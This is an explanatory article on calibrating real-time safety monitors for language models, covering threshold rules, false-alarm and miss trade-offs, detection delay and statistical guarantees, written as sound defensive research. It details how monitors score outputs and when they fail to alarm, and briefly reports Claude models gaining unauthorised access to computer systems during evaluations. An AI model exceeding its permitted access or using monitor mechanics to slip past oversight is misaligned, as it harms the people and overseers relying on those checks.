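# How strict false-alarm guarantees affect the speed of AI safety monitors: calibration data, tolerance and detection delay

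## How a monitor turns scores into alarms

A safety monitor is a program that checks a language model's output as it is generated and raises an alarm when the output looks unsafe. The alarm may stop the generation, call a slower and better checker, or alert a person. The monitor usually combines a second model, called the verifier, which scores how safe the output looks so far, with a rule that uses the scores to decide whether to raise the alarm. The simplest rule raises it when a score falls below a threshold.

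The threshold determines how often the monitor interrupts harmless work and how far a harmful output runs before it is stopped. Developers therefore set the threshold using labeled examples, so that one error rate, usually the false-alarm rate, stays under a limit they can accept. Statistical methods can turn that limit into a guarantee. Stricter guarantees lead to lower thresholds, so the alarm comes later, if at all.

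### Why the alarm should come during generation

According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the mainstream open guard models of the time judged a response only once it was complete. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Judgment to Interference* that a service using such a model can either show the text immediately and withdraw it if the check finds a problem, by which time the user has already read it, or hold the text back until the check is over, which makes every user wait. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that checking only complete responses wastes computing on text the model should have stopped producing. Li and colleagues built a monitor that reads each token (a word or a fragment of one) as it appears. It came close to the accuracy of full-text checks after seeing 18% of the response on average.

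The case is stronger for agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by running commands and calling tools, because an action is often harder to take back than a sentence. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent tried and failed to repair a phone's picture messaging. The monitor first warned at step 13, and the final verdict came at step 20, so there was time to step in. In a more serious case, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had watched some high-risk evaluations live, but had generally run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since added a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

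Even an alarm raised while the model is running cannot undo earlier steps, so the number of steps that pass before it matters a good deal. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that when the safety classifiers on that Anthropic model block a response midway, another model can take over, but the text already sent to the user stays.

### From scores to an alarm

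In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) study the simplest form of the threshold rule. An *output* is a complete response, reasoning chain or conversation, made up of *steps*, which may be tokens, reasoning steps or turns. Each output has one label, safe or unsafe. "Unsafe" can mean harmful, but it can also mean wrong, as with an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. After each step t, the verifier returns a *verifier score* s_t, and a lower score means less safe. For mathematics, they used scores from a process reward model, which is trained to judge each step of a solution. For conversations, they used the probability that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, gave to the verdict "safe". The monitor raises an alarm at the first step whose score is below the *threshold* λ. The same λ applies at every step and stays fixed while the monitor runs.

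Two invented conversations illustrate the rule. In the first, a user asks a chatbot for help with an email to customers, and over five turns the request becomes one for a phishing message in a bank's name. In the second, which is harmless, someone preparing a staff training course asks how to recognise such messages. The verifier gives a score after each of the chatbot's replies.

| Conversation | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Lowest score |
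|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email (unsafe) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Staff training (safe) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.41 |

With λ = 0.3, the monitor stops the phishing conversation at turn 4 and lets the training conversation continue. With λ = 0.6, it stops the phishing conversation a turn earlier, but it also interrupts the training conversation at turn 3, where a sample message briefly lowered the score. The score later recovers to 0.94, but the alarm has already gone off. With λ = 0.05, the monitor raises no alarm in either conversation.

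Whether a conversation ever triggers an alarm depends only on the last column. If some score is below λ, then the lowest score is below λ, and if the lowest score is below λ, then some score is. In symbols, for an output of T steps:

some s_t < λ  ⇔  min(s₁, …, s_T) < λ

A developer with a few hundred finished outputs can calibrate a fixed threshold using only each output's *lowest score*, because an output sets off an alarm exactly when that score crosses the threshold. The threshold can therefore be set from a single list of numbers, whatever the lengths of the outputs and however strongly the scores within one output depend on each other. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to image generators that reproduce their training pictures, but keeps the highest score of each run because high scores are the suspicious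 ones there.

A conversation's lowest score does not determine when the alarm comes. The phishing conversation reaches its lowest score, 0.07, at turn 5, but with λ = 0.3 the alarm comes at turn 4. Finding the turn of the alarm requires the whole row of the table, so a guarantee about lowest scores does not guarantee how quickly the alarm comes.

### False alarms, misses and delay

The *false alarm rate* is the share of safe outputs that the monitor flags at any step. The *missed detection rate* is the share of unsafe outputs that it never flags. Many papers report its complement, *power*, the share of unsafe outputs that the monitor flags. The false alarm rate is calculated only over safe outputs and the missed detection rate only over unsafe ones, so neither depends on how common unsafe outputs are. The user sets the *tolerance*, written ε, which is the highest error rate they will accept.

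The words "at any step" in the first definition matter because a monitor checks a long output many times, and each check can raise a false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that if checks err independently with probability p, the chance of at least one false alarm over n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A rate of 5% per check becomes 22.6% over five checks, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. Scores at neighbouring steps usually move together, so the real figure tends to be lower. Without any assumption about dependence, we know only that it lies between p and np (or 1, if np exceeds 1). A developer who measures errors per step therefore cannot know how often users will encounter a false alarm.

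One solution is to divide the tolerance equally among the steps. Jing and colleagues compared this with calibrating on the most extreme score in each run, using 18 steps and a tolerance of 5%. For one of their two signals, dividing the tolerance produced false alarms on only 1.7% of harmless runs, against 5.0% for the extreme score. Both methods caught more than 99% of the memorised images, but calibrating on the extreme score caught them earlier in the generation.

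*Detection delay* is how much of an unsafe output appears before the alarm, measured in steps or as a fraction of the output's length. In the phishing example, an alarm at turn 4 of 5 is a delay of 0.8, and one at turn 3 is a delay of 0.6. Schirmer and colleagues average this fraction over the unsafe outputs that the monitor flags, though other averages are possible. They measure delay from the start of the output, not from the first harmful sentence, because the label applies to the whole output. A delay of 0.8 may therefore mean that the monitor was slow or that the conversation was harmless for most of its length.

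Raising the threshold λ can add alarms but never remove one, because any score below a given threshold is also below every higher one. For a single output, the first step that scores below λ can only stay the same or move earlier. A higher λ therefore means more false alarms, fewer misses and earlier alarms, and a lower λ means the reverse. Changing λ cannot improve all three at once, which would require a better verifier or a different alarm rule.

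When the error to limit is the false alarm rate, the cautious choice is a lower λ, so a "conservative" threshold is one that makes the monitor raise fewer alarms. Statistical papers usually use the word this way, and it has that meaning below unless otherwise noted. Many people expect nearly the opposite from a conservative safety system. For example, Bricken and colleagues call the Fable 5 safeguards "deliberately conservative" and mean that benign technical work sometimes triggers them. If a developer limits missed detections instead, the cautious choice is a higher λ.

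### The calibration set

To choose λ, a developer holds back a *calibration set* of finished, labeled outputs. If the aim is to limit false alarms, the developer uses only the safe ones, whose number is n, runs the verifier over them and sorts them by their lowest score. Suppose n is 200 and the tolerance is 5%. Setting λ equal to the eleventh-smallest of these scores puts exactly ten outputs, or 5% of this set, below it (assuming no ties). But another set of 200 would have given a somewhat different λ. How much lower λ must be to allow for this variation depends on whether the limit has to hold on average over possible calibration sets or for nearly every one of them.

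Either way, the calibration outputs must resemble the outputs that the monitor will score in use. The formal condition is *exchangeability*, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) treats as the basic requirement of conformal prediction, the family of methods behind much of this calibration. Random quantities are exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) describes this as the index being immaterial. In practice, this means that calibration and deployment outputs come from the same source and that only chance determines which outputs are in which set.

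Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable, although each card changes the odds for the next. If safe outputs are exchangeable and there are no ties, the lowest score of a new one is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when ranked with the lowest scores of the n calibration outputs. With 99 calibration outputs, the chance that the new output's lowest score falls below all of theirs is 1 in 100, whatever the distribution of the scores. Gao points out that the stronger, high-probability kind of guarantee requires the calibration outputs to be independent draws.

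Jing and colleagues also require the verifier's scoring function to be final before calibration begins. If a developer trains the verifier on the calibration outputs, or tunes it until their scores look good, those scores are no longer comparable to the scores of new outputs, and the ranks become meaningless.

### Calibrated scores and calibrated thresholds

Many verifiers return a score that looks like a probability, but using that score directly is not a substitute for a calibration set. Even if a score of 0.01 correctly means that an output has a 1% chance of being good, raising an alarm at 0.01 or below does not give a false-alarm rate of about 1% on good outputs.

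*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives a small counterexample with a score that takes only two values. Of 100,000 outputs, 99,000 score 0.005 and 1,000 score 0.5. The score is calibrated in the usual sense, because 0.5% of the first group (495 outputs) and half of the second (500 outputs) are good.

| Score | Outputs | Good outputs | Alarm at 0.01 or below? |
|---|---|---|---|
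| 0.005 | 99,000 | 495 | yes |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 | no |

The rule flags 495 of the 995 good outputs, so the false alarm rate is about 50%, not 1%. A calibrated score gives the share of outputs with that score that are good, while the false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that have a low score. Converting one to the other requires knowing how common good outputs are, and in this example they make up just under 1% of all outputs.

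When most outputs are safe, the same shortcut fails in the other direction, and the monitor raises fewer alarms than the user would allow. Suppose 95% of outputs are safe and a single check flags the 5% of outputs whose calibrated score is at most 0.01. At most 1% of the flagged outputs are safe, or 0.05% of all outputs. The false alarm rate is therefore at most about 0.05%, far below the 1% the user was willing to accept.

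Repeated checks make the problem worse, because calibrating the score at each step separately does little to ensure that the lowest score in a run is calibrated. Sadhuka and colleagues tested this on agents that answer questions and solve mathematics problems. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, they set a target false-alarm rate of 40% and raised an alarm whenever the verifier's raw score dropped below 0.4. This rule flagged 60% of the successful runs. Recalibrating the scores did not reliably keep the rate under the target either. When they kept the raw scores and instead chose the threshold from calibration runs, with a high-probability guarantee of meeting the target, the rate fell to 12%, but the share of failed runs that the monitor caught also fell, from 84% to 36%.

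A calibrated threshold can limit false alarms whatever the score means. If every score between 0 and 1 were squared, the scores would no longer be accurate probabilities, but the calibrated threshold would shift to match and the monitor would flag the same outputs at the same steps. The false alarm rate also stays the same if unsafe outputs become more or less common, as long as the safe ones don't change. Schirmer and colleagues tested a signal that was never meant as a safety probability, the log-probability that the generating model had assigned to the least likely token in each step. Calibration can limit false alarms with such a signal, but it cannot make the signal informative. In their mathematics experiment, at a tolerance of about 0.3, the monitor caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions using the process reward model's scores and around half using the log-probabilities.

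## Two kinds of guarantee and the thresholds they set

The threshold in the earlier example, which flags exactly ten of 200 safe calibration outputs for a tolerance of 5%, is slightly too high. Its false alarm rate averages 11/201, or about 5.5%, over possible calibration sets, and in any one deployment the true rate has a 58% chance of exceeding 5%. Developers commonly use one of two corrections. Conformal risk control brings the average down to the tolerance, which in this example requires a threshold that flags nine calibration outputs instead of ten. An upper confidence bound makes it unlikely that a particular calibration set leads to a rate above the tolerance. If the developer accepts a 10% chance of exceeding the tolerance, the threshold can flag only five.

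R(λ) is the true false alarm rate at threshold λ, the probability that a new safe output has a lowest score below λ. Nobody can observe R(λ) directly. The developer's chosen threshold, λ̂, depends on the calibration set, and so does its true rate R(λ̂).

The *average guarantee* limits the mean of R(λ̂) over calibration sets:

E[R(λ̂)] ≤ ε

Some calibration sets can lead to rates above ε, provided that others lead to rates far enough below it. The *high-probability guarantee* limits how often the rate exceeds ε at all:

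P(R(λ̂) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the *failure probability*, which the user also chooses. With ε = 5% and δ = 10%, at least 90% of calibration sets must lead to a true rate of 5% or less, and the guarantee doesn't limit the rate for the rest. Schirmer and colleagues calibrate their monitors both ways and call the resulting rules conformal risk control (CRC) and upper confidence bound (UCB).

### The CRC rule

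*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) derives the CRC rule for any bounded loss that never rises as the user becomes more cautious. The argument is short for the simplest such loss, a false alarm, which is 1 if the monitor flags a safe output and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the developer could see the lowest score of each of the n safe calibration outputs and of the next safe output the monitor will check. The developer could then set the highest threshold that flags at most a fraction ε of these n + 1 outputs. Under exchangeability, the new output is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so it would set off a false alarm with probability at most ε.

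In reality the developer cannot see the new output's score, but can assume the worst, which is that the threshold flags it. If the threshold flags k of the calibration outputs, the total is then k + 1, and the rule becomes

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

Assuming the worst can only lower the threshold from the one the developer would have set with full knowledge. A lower threshold cannot add false alarms, so the new output's chance of a false alarm stays at or below ε. The developer finds the largest whole number k that satisfies the inequality and sets λ to the (k + 1)th-smallest of the lowest scores. With n = 200 and ε = 5%, k + 1 can be at most 10.05, so k is 9.

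This rule leaves very little of the tolerance unused. For a yes/no loss and continuous scores, the average false alarm rate is within 1/(n + 1) of the tolerance, and the gap exists only because k must be a whole number. Graded losses, which can take values between 0 and 1, can leave more unused. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, give a method that computes how much of the allowed error CRC leaves unused and uses it to make a less cautious choice, under the same average guarantee. They tested it on an image classifier that returns a set of possible labels, with 50 calibration images and a target of 15%. Applying the method repeatedly raised the average risk from 14.21% to 14.95% and cut the mean set size from 10.77 labels to 8.92. A monitor with a fixed threshold has less to gain, because with 100 safe outputs and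 a tolerance of 10%, CRC already averages 9.9%.

### The UCB rule

The high-probability guarantee requires a margin for sampling error. If a threshold λ flags k of the n safe calibration outputs, the observed rate k/n may by chance be lower than the true rate R(λ). The developer therefore calculates an *upper confidence bound* (UCB), U(λ), which is at least as large as R(λ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The UCB rule picks the highest λ for which U(λ) ≤ ε. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) introduced this calibration method for classifiers that return sets of answers, and Schirmer and colleagues apply it to alarms.

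The bound holds with probability 1 − δ at any single threshold fixed in advance, but under this rule the developer tries every possible threshold and keeps the most favorable one that passes. Such a search normally requires a correction, because a few of the many bounds will be too low by chance.

No correction is needed here, because the false alarm rate can only rise with λ. Let λ* be the threshold at which the true rate is exactly ε. Thresholds at or below λ* are acceptable, and those above it are not. Suppose the developer chooses an unacceptable threshold, so that λ̂ > λ* but U(λ̂) ≤ ε. The monitor flags no more calibration outputs at λ* than at λ̂, so the bound at λ* is also at most ε. Apart from exact ties, this means the bound at λ* is below the true rate there. That happens with probability at most δ, because λ* depends only on the verifier and the users' traffic, not on which calibration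 set the developer draws. The developer can therefore choose an unacceptable threshold only if the bound fails at λ*, and doesn't need to know the value of λ* for the guarantee to hold.

The step from λ̂ to λ* assumes that the bound grows with the number of flagged outputs. Some bounds also depend on other features of the data and can dip as λ rises. Bates and colleagues allow for this by requiring the bound to pass at the chosen threshold and at every more cautious one.

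*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) gives an idea of how much correcting for the search would lower the number of false alarms permitted in calibration. It simulates classifiers that return sets of labels, where an error is a set that omits the true label, but errors are counted in the same way as false alarms. One of its methods uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality, which bounds the error at all thresholds simultaneously. With 500 calibration examples and ε = δ = 10%, this method permits 21 errors in the calibration set, while the best pointwise bounds permit at least 40.

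Both rules depend on monotonicity, but some error rates a developer might care about are not monotone. For example, the share of alarms that are false can go up or down as λ rises, because a higher threshold adds both true and false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct non-monotone losses for which the CRC rule's average loss comes arbitrarily close to the worst possible value, whatever the tolerance. Bates and colleagues note that without monotonicity, the UCB rule would have to go back to a bound that holds across all thresholds.

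### How the true rate varies between calibration sets

CRC and UCB both set λ to the (k + 1)th-smallest of the lowest scores and differ only in k. For any given k, we can calculate exactly how the true false alarm rate varies.

Assume that the calibration outputs are independent and that the scores are continuous, so there are no ties. Replace each calibration output's lowest score by the share of all safe outputs, in the whole population, that have a smaller one. These shares behave like independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the verifier. The true false alarm rate at λ̂ is the (k + 1)th-smallest of them, and the (k + 1)th-smallest of n such numbers follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1:

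R(λ̂) ~ Beta(k + 1, n − k)

The mean of this distribution is (k + 1)/(n + 1), which is the left side of the CRC rule. CRC therefore picks the largest k whose mean false alarm rate is within the tolerance.

The chance of exceeding the tolerance is just as easy to obtain. The (k + 1)th-smallest number is above ε exactly when at most k of the n numbers are at or below ε. How many of them are at or below ε is a binomial count, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. So

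P(R(λ̂) > ε) = P(Binomial(n, ε) ≤ k)

The least cautious rule that gives the high-probability guarantee picks the largest k for which this probability is at most δ. It is the UCB rule with the exact binomial bound, described below.

Neither formula depends on the verifier, so a poor verifier and an excellent one have the same distribution of false alarm rates after calibration. Both guarantees still hold when scores are tied. The monitor raises an alarm only when a score is strictly below λ, so ties can only reduce the false alarm rate.

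Independence matters more for the high-probability guarantee than for the average guarantee, which needs only exchangeable data. In the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the high-probability guarantee works because the sorted calibration scores settle close to their true positions in the population as n grows. The scores may not settle this way if the data are merely exchangeable.

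### A worked example with 100 safe outputs

With n = 100, ε = 10% and δ = 10%, k + 1 can be at most 10.1 for CRC, so k is 9 and λ is the tenth-smallest lowest score. The true false alarm rate follows a Beta(10, 91) distribution with a mean of 10/101, or 9.9%, just below the 10% limit that CRC guarantees on average.

The true false-alarm rate varies from one calibration set to another. In about nine cases out of ten, it lies between 5.5% and 15%. It exceeds 10% with probability 45%, which is the chance that a Binomial(100, 0.1) count is 9 or less. Nearly half of the developers who follow the CRC rule correctly will therefore deploy a monitor that exceeds their chosen tolerance.

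For the high-probability guarantee, the developer needs the largest k at which the binomial probability is no more than 10%:

| Flagged calibration outputs (k) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the true rate exceeds 10% | 2.4% | 5.8% | 11.7% | 20.6% | 32.1% | 45.1% |

The answer is k = 5, which lowers λ to the sixth-smallest lowest score. The true false-alarm rate now follows a Beta(6, 95) distribution, whose mean is 6/101, or 5.9%. On average, about four percentage points of the user's 10% tolerance therefore go unused. Part of this gap comes from rounding, because k must be a whole number. With five flagged outputs, the true rate has a 5.8% chance of exceeding the tolerance, and with six that chance would be above the permitted 10%.

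Suppose the ten smallest of the lowest scores were 0.03, 0.08, 0.12, 0.17, 0.22, 0.29, 0.38, 0.41, 0.49 and 0.58. CRC would set λ at 0.58, and the exact UCB rule would set it at 0.29. In the phishing conversation described earlier, the alarm would be raised at turn 3 under CRC and at turn 4 under the UCB rule.

The guarantees apply to the long-run false-alarm rate, and the rate over the next hundred safe outputs can be higher. Zwart simulated a million calibrations with these settings, each followed by 100 new examples. The observed error rate in those 100 was above 10% in 41% of cases with the average rule and in 9.6% with the high-probability rule. The 9.6% is higher than 5.8% because it includes chance variation in the new examples as well as in the calibration set. A developer who sees eleven false alarms in the first hundred safe outputs therefore has little reason yet to think the calibration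 went wrong.

With n = 1,000 and the same ε and δ, CRC allows 99 flagged outputs and the exact UCB rule allows 87. The mean false alarm rates are 10.0% and 8.8%, so the unused tolerance under UCB falls to 1.2 points. The chance that a CRC threshold's true false alarm rate exceeds ε rises slightly to 48%, because the distribution of that rate is centered almost exactly on ε. With more data, however, the excess is usually smaller, and the true rate under CRC now lies between about 8.5% and 11.6% nine times out of ten.

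Angelopoulos and colleagues saw a similar spread when they measured a graded loss, the share of tumor pixels that a segmentation model misses in images of the gut. They used 1,000 calibration images and a tolerance of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

### Choosing an upper confidence bound

The figure of 5 flagged outputs in 100 depends on using the best available bound for yes/no losses. Other bounds give the same guarantee with a lower threshold. In the table, ε and δ are both 10%, the mean is the average true false-alarm rate, and the last column for each n is the chance that the true rate exceeds 10%.

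| Rule | Flagged, n = 100 | Mean | Above 10% | Flagged, n = 1,000 | Mean | Above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRC | 9 | 9.9% | 45% | 99 | 10.0% | 48% |
| UCB, exact binomial | 5 | 5.9% | 5.8% | 87 | 8.8% | 9.2% |
| UCB, Hoeffding–Bentkus | 4 | 5.0% | 2.4% | 82 | 8.3% | 3.0% |
| UCB, empirical Bernstein | 0 | 1.0% | under 0.1% | 72 | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| UCB, simple Hoeffding | no threshold | – | – | 66 | 6.7% | under 0.1% |

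The *simple Hoeffding* bound adds a fixed margin to the observed rate:

U = k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For n = 100 and δ = 10%, the margin is 10.7 percentage points. Even a threshold that flags no calibration outputs therefore has a bound above 10%, so no threshold passes and the developer cannot switch the monitor on. The margin is this wide because it has to cover the most variable case, in which about half of the losses are 1. The count varies much less when the false alarm rate is near 10%. Bates and colleagues present this bound only as an illustration and recommend against using it.

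The *exact binomial* bound, or Clopper–Pearson bound, uses the fact that the number of flagged outputs at a fixed threshold has a binomial distribution. The bound is the true rate p at which k or fewer flagged outputs would have probability exactly δ. With 5 flagged outputs in 100 the bound is 9.1%, which passes, and with 6 it is 10.3%, which fails. Bates and colleagues say that when every loss is 0 or 1, this bound is the most precise and "should always be used".

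Schirmer and colleagues instead used the *Hoeffding–Bentkus* bound, which also works for graded losses. It combines two limits on the probability of a low count. One is a sharper version of Hoeffding's inequality, and the other, due to Bentkus, is e (about 2.72) times the binomial probability. For a yes/no loss, that factor loosens the bound unnecessarily. With 5 flagged outputs, it raises the binomial probability from 5.8% to 15.7%, and Hoeffding's limit is higher still at 18.8%, so the rule has to stop at 4 flagged outputs. With the exact bound, their UCB thresholds would have been slightly higher or unchanged under the same guarantee.

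The *empirical Bernstein* bound tries to do better than Hoeffding by measuring how much the losses vary. With σ̂ as the standard deviation of the observed losses, it is

U = k/n + σ̂ √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

When few outputs are flagged, σ̂ is small and the middle term shrinks. The last term does not depend on how many are flagged. At n = 100 it uses 7.1 of the 10 points allowed, so a threshold passes only if it flags nothing in the calibration set. At n = 1,000 the last term falls to 0.7 points, and the bound allows 72 flagged outputs, compared with 66 under simple Hoeffding.

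*Betting* bounds come from an imaginary game in which a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, one calibration output at a time, that the false alarm rate is below ε. If the stake is ν, each output that the monitor does not flag multiplies the wealth by 1 + νε, and each flagged output multiplies it by 1 − ν(1 − ε). If the true rate is ε or more, the game is at best fair, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The developer accepts a threshold when the wealth reaches 1/δ.

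For δ = 10%, the target is 10. Suppose ε is 10% and the monitor flags 4 of the 100 outputs. With the best fixed stake, two thirds, the gambler finishes with 12.6. If the monitor flags 5, the gambler can't finish with more than 5.3 using any fixed stake. Bates and colleagues use a version by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas in which the stake changes with the losses seen so far. The result of this version depends on the order of the outputs, so the table has no row for it.

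Bates and colleagues compared the bounds in simulations with samples of 100 to 10,000 and a million repetitions per setting. This betting bound was the tightest for the graded losses they tried and about as tight as Hoeffding–Bentkus for yes/no losses, and they recommend it for graded losses. A monitor would have a graded loss if, for example, the developer counted a false alarm near the end of an answer as less serious than one at the start.

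They also tested the normal approximation taught in introductory statistics courses, and it did not always deliver the promised confidence, especially when the true rate was small. In the example above, with n = 100 and ε = δ = 10%, the approximation accepts 6 flagged outputs, and the real chance of failure is 11.7%. The problem is much worse with a tolerance of 1%. A threshold that flags none of the 100 calibration outputs has an estimated standard deviation of zero, so the approximation gives an upper bound of zero and accepts the threshold. The true rate then exceeds 1% in 37% of calibrations.

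*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) contains the largest comparison on language-model outputs. The task is abstention rather than raising alarms. A model answers a question, labels the names in a text or fills in a data record, and the system shows the result only if a reliability score is high enough. The aim is to keep the average error of the shown results below a target. Although conformal risk control is in the title, all three methods in the main comparison give high-probability guarantees.

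Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, reliability score and target, using six open-weight models, targets of up to 20% and δ = 10%. A bound *certifies* a combination if at least one threshold passes. Hoeffding's bound certified 51 combinations, the empirical Bernstein bound 72 and a betting method 80. The Bernstein bound certified every combination that Hoeffding's did, and the betting method certified every combination that the Bernstein bound did. The betting method's lead was widest when labels were scarce. With a tenth of the data for calibration, it certified 4.2% of combinations, while Bernstein certified 1.9% and Hoeffding 1.1%.

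These counts are low mainly because the models were wrong too often. On most of the datasets, their average error was so far above the target that, with any bound, they could meet it only by withholding many answers. The choice of bound mattered most where the losses varied little. Among the 88 low-variance combinations, Hoeffding certified 47 and betting certified 72, while among the other 628 they certified 4 and 8. False alarms at a small tolerance also have low variance, so Bernstein's advantage over Hoeffding should carry over to monitors, and the table above shows it at both sample sizes.

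The order changed at looser targets. At a target of 30%, Hoeffding certified 42 of 179 combinations, betting 41 and Bernstein 35. High-variance tasks can be certified at such targets, and for these tasks Bernstein's additional last term widens the bound by more than its variance estimate narrows it.

Kotte also tested how often certified thresholds violated the target on test data. Pooled over five random splits, this happened in 1 of 261 cases for Hoeffding, 1 of 361 for Bernstein, 1 of 409 for betting and 6 of 479 for Hoeffding–Bentkus, which is never looser than Hoeffding. The guarantee allowed violations in about a tenth of cases, so all four bounds were much more cautious than the user had asked for. Kotte's main comparison omits the exact binomial bound, which can be used for a plain false alarm rate and makes most of the comparison irrelevant to a monitor with a fixed threshold.

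### Converting one guarantee into the other

A high-probability guarantee implies an average guarantee. In the worst case, the false alarm rate is ε for a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets and 100% for the rest, so the mean is ε(1 − δ) + δ, which is less than ε + δ. With ε = δ = 10%, the average rate is at most 19%.

The reverse conversion uses Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity with mean m exceeds ε with probability at most m/ε. So if the average rate is at most εδ, the rate exceeds ε with probability at most δ. A developer who wants ε = δ = 10% can run CRC with a tolerance of 1%.

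Both conversions are correct, but they allow far fewer flagged outputs than calibrating directly for the desired guarantee. With 100 safe outputs, CRC at 1% allows none, compared with 5 for the exact binomial rule. With 1,000, it allows 9, compared with 87. In the other direction, a developer could obtain an average guarantee of 10% from a high-probability one with ε = δ = 5%, but with 100 safe outputs this allows only one flagged output, while CRC allows nine. The conversions are this strict because they have to cover distributions in which the false-alarm rate is usually zero and occasionally very high, and the rate of a calibrated threshold does not vary in that way.

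The Beta distribution gives a much better exchange rate. The exact UCB threshold for n = 100 and ε = δ = 10% is the same as the CRC threshold for a tolerance of 6%, since both allow five flagged outputs. In general, the exact UCB rule is CRC run at a stricter tolerance. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the two tolerances differ by an amount of order 1/√n. For δ = 10%, a good approximation to the difference is

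1.28 √(ε(1 − ε)/n)

This is 3.8 points for n = 100 and 1.2 points for n = 1,000, close to the exact differences of 4.1 and 1.2. With ten times as much data, the difference due to the stronger guarantee is about a third as large.

The Beta distribution also implies that an exact UCB threshold satisfies the average guarantee at ε, not just at ε + δ, as long as δ is below about 37%. A developer who uses the exact UCB rule with δ = 10% therefore has both guarantees. CRC does not ensure both, as the 45% in the worked example shows.

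### When each guarantee suits a user

A company that calibrates a monitor once and runs it for a year gets a single draw from the distribution of false alarm rates. It gains little from knowing that other calibration sets would have led to lower rates. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, a 2025 review, suggests that the high-probability guarantee may be more relevant in practice for this kind of reason.

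The average guarantee makes more sense when there are many calibrations. Suppose a provider has 50 customers with equal traffic and sets a separate threshold for each, using 100 safe outputs per customer and a tolerance of 10%. With CRC, about 23 customers will have a false alarm rate above 10%, but the overall rate will be close to 9.9%. If the provider mainly cares about the total, for instance because one team of reviewers handles every alarm, CRC is enough and keeps the thresholds higher. If each customer has a contract that limits false alarms to 10%, the provider needs the high-probability guarantee. With the exact binomial bound, about three customers would be over the limit. The same reasoning applies to a company that recalibrates every week on fresh data.

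Schirmer and colleagues recommend the UCB rule when a single safety violation would have serious consequences and enough calibration outputs are available. When the controlled error is the false alarm rate, however, a "violation" means too many interruptions to harmless work. UCB makes that unlikely, but it also leads to more misses and later alarms. This trade-off is worthwhile when false alarms have a hard limit, such as the number of cases reviewers can handle in a day. A developer who mainly fears missed attacks should either accept CRC's looser control of false alarms or put the strict guarantee on missed detections instead.

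## How many calibration examples a tolerance requires

With 40 safe calibration outputs and a tolerance of 5%, a developer can switch on a monitor under the average guarantee but not under the high-probability guarantee with δ = 10%. Five more outputs would be enough for the high-probability guarantee too, but the monitor's false alarm rate would then average about 2.2%, less than half the tolerance. To raise that average to 4.5%, nine tenths of the tolerance, the developer would need about 3,100 outputs. The number of outputs a monitor needs to alarm at all therefore has to be calculated separately from the number it needs to use most of its tolerance.

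### The smallest calibration set that allows an alarm

The most cautious threshold a calibration set can supply is the smallest of its lowest scores. It flags no calibration output, so k = 0, but it will flag a later output that scores lower. If this threshold fails the rule, every higher one fails too.

For CRC, putting k = 0 into the rule gives 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε, or

n ≥ 1/ε − 1

For the high-probability guarantee, recall λ*, the threshold at which the true false alarm rate is exactly ε. The smallest calibration score is above λ* only if all n scores are. Each one is above it with probability 1 − ε, so all of them are with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. This must be no more than δ, which gives

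n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

Sadhuka and colleagues derive this condition for their agent monitor. Gao points out that such minimum sample sizes are older than language-model monitors and come from Neyman–Pearson classification, a branch of statistics that limits one type of error and then minimizes the other.

| Tolerance ε | CRC | Exact UCB, δ = 10% | Exact UCB, δ = 1% | Simple Hoeffding, δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
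| 10% | 9 | 22 | 44 | 116 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 90 | 461 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 459 | 11,513 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,302 | 4,603 | 1,151,293 |

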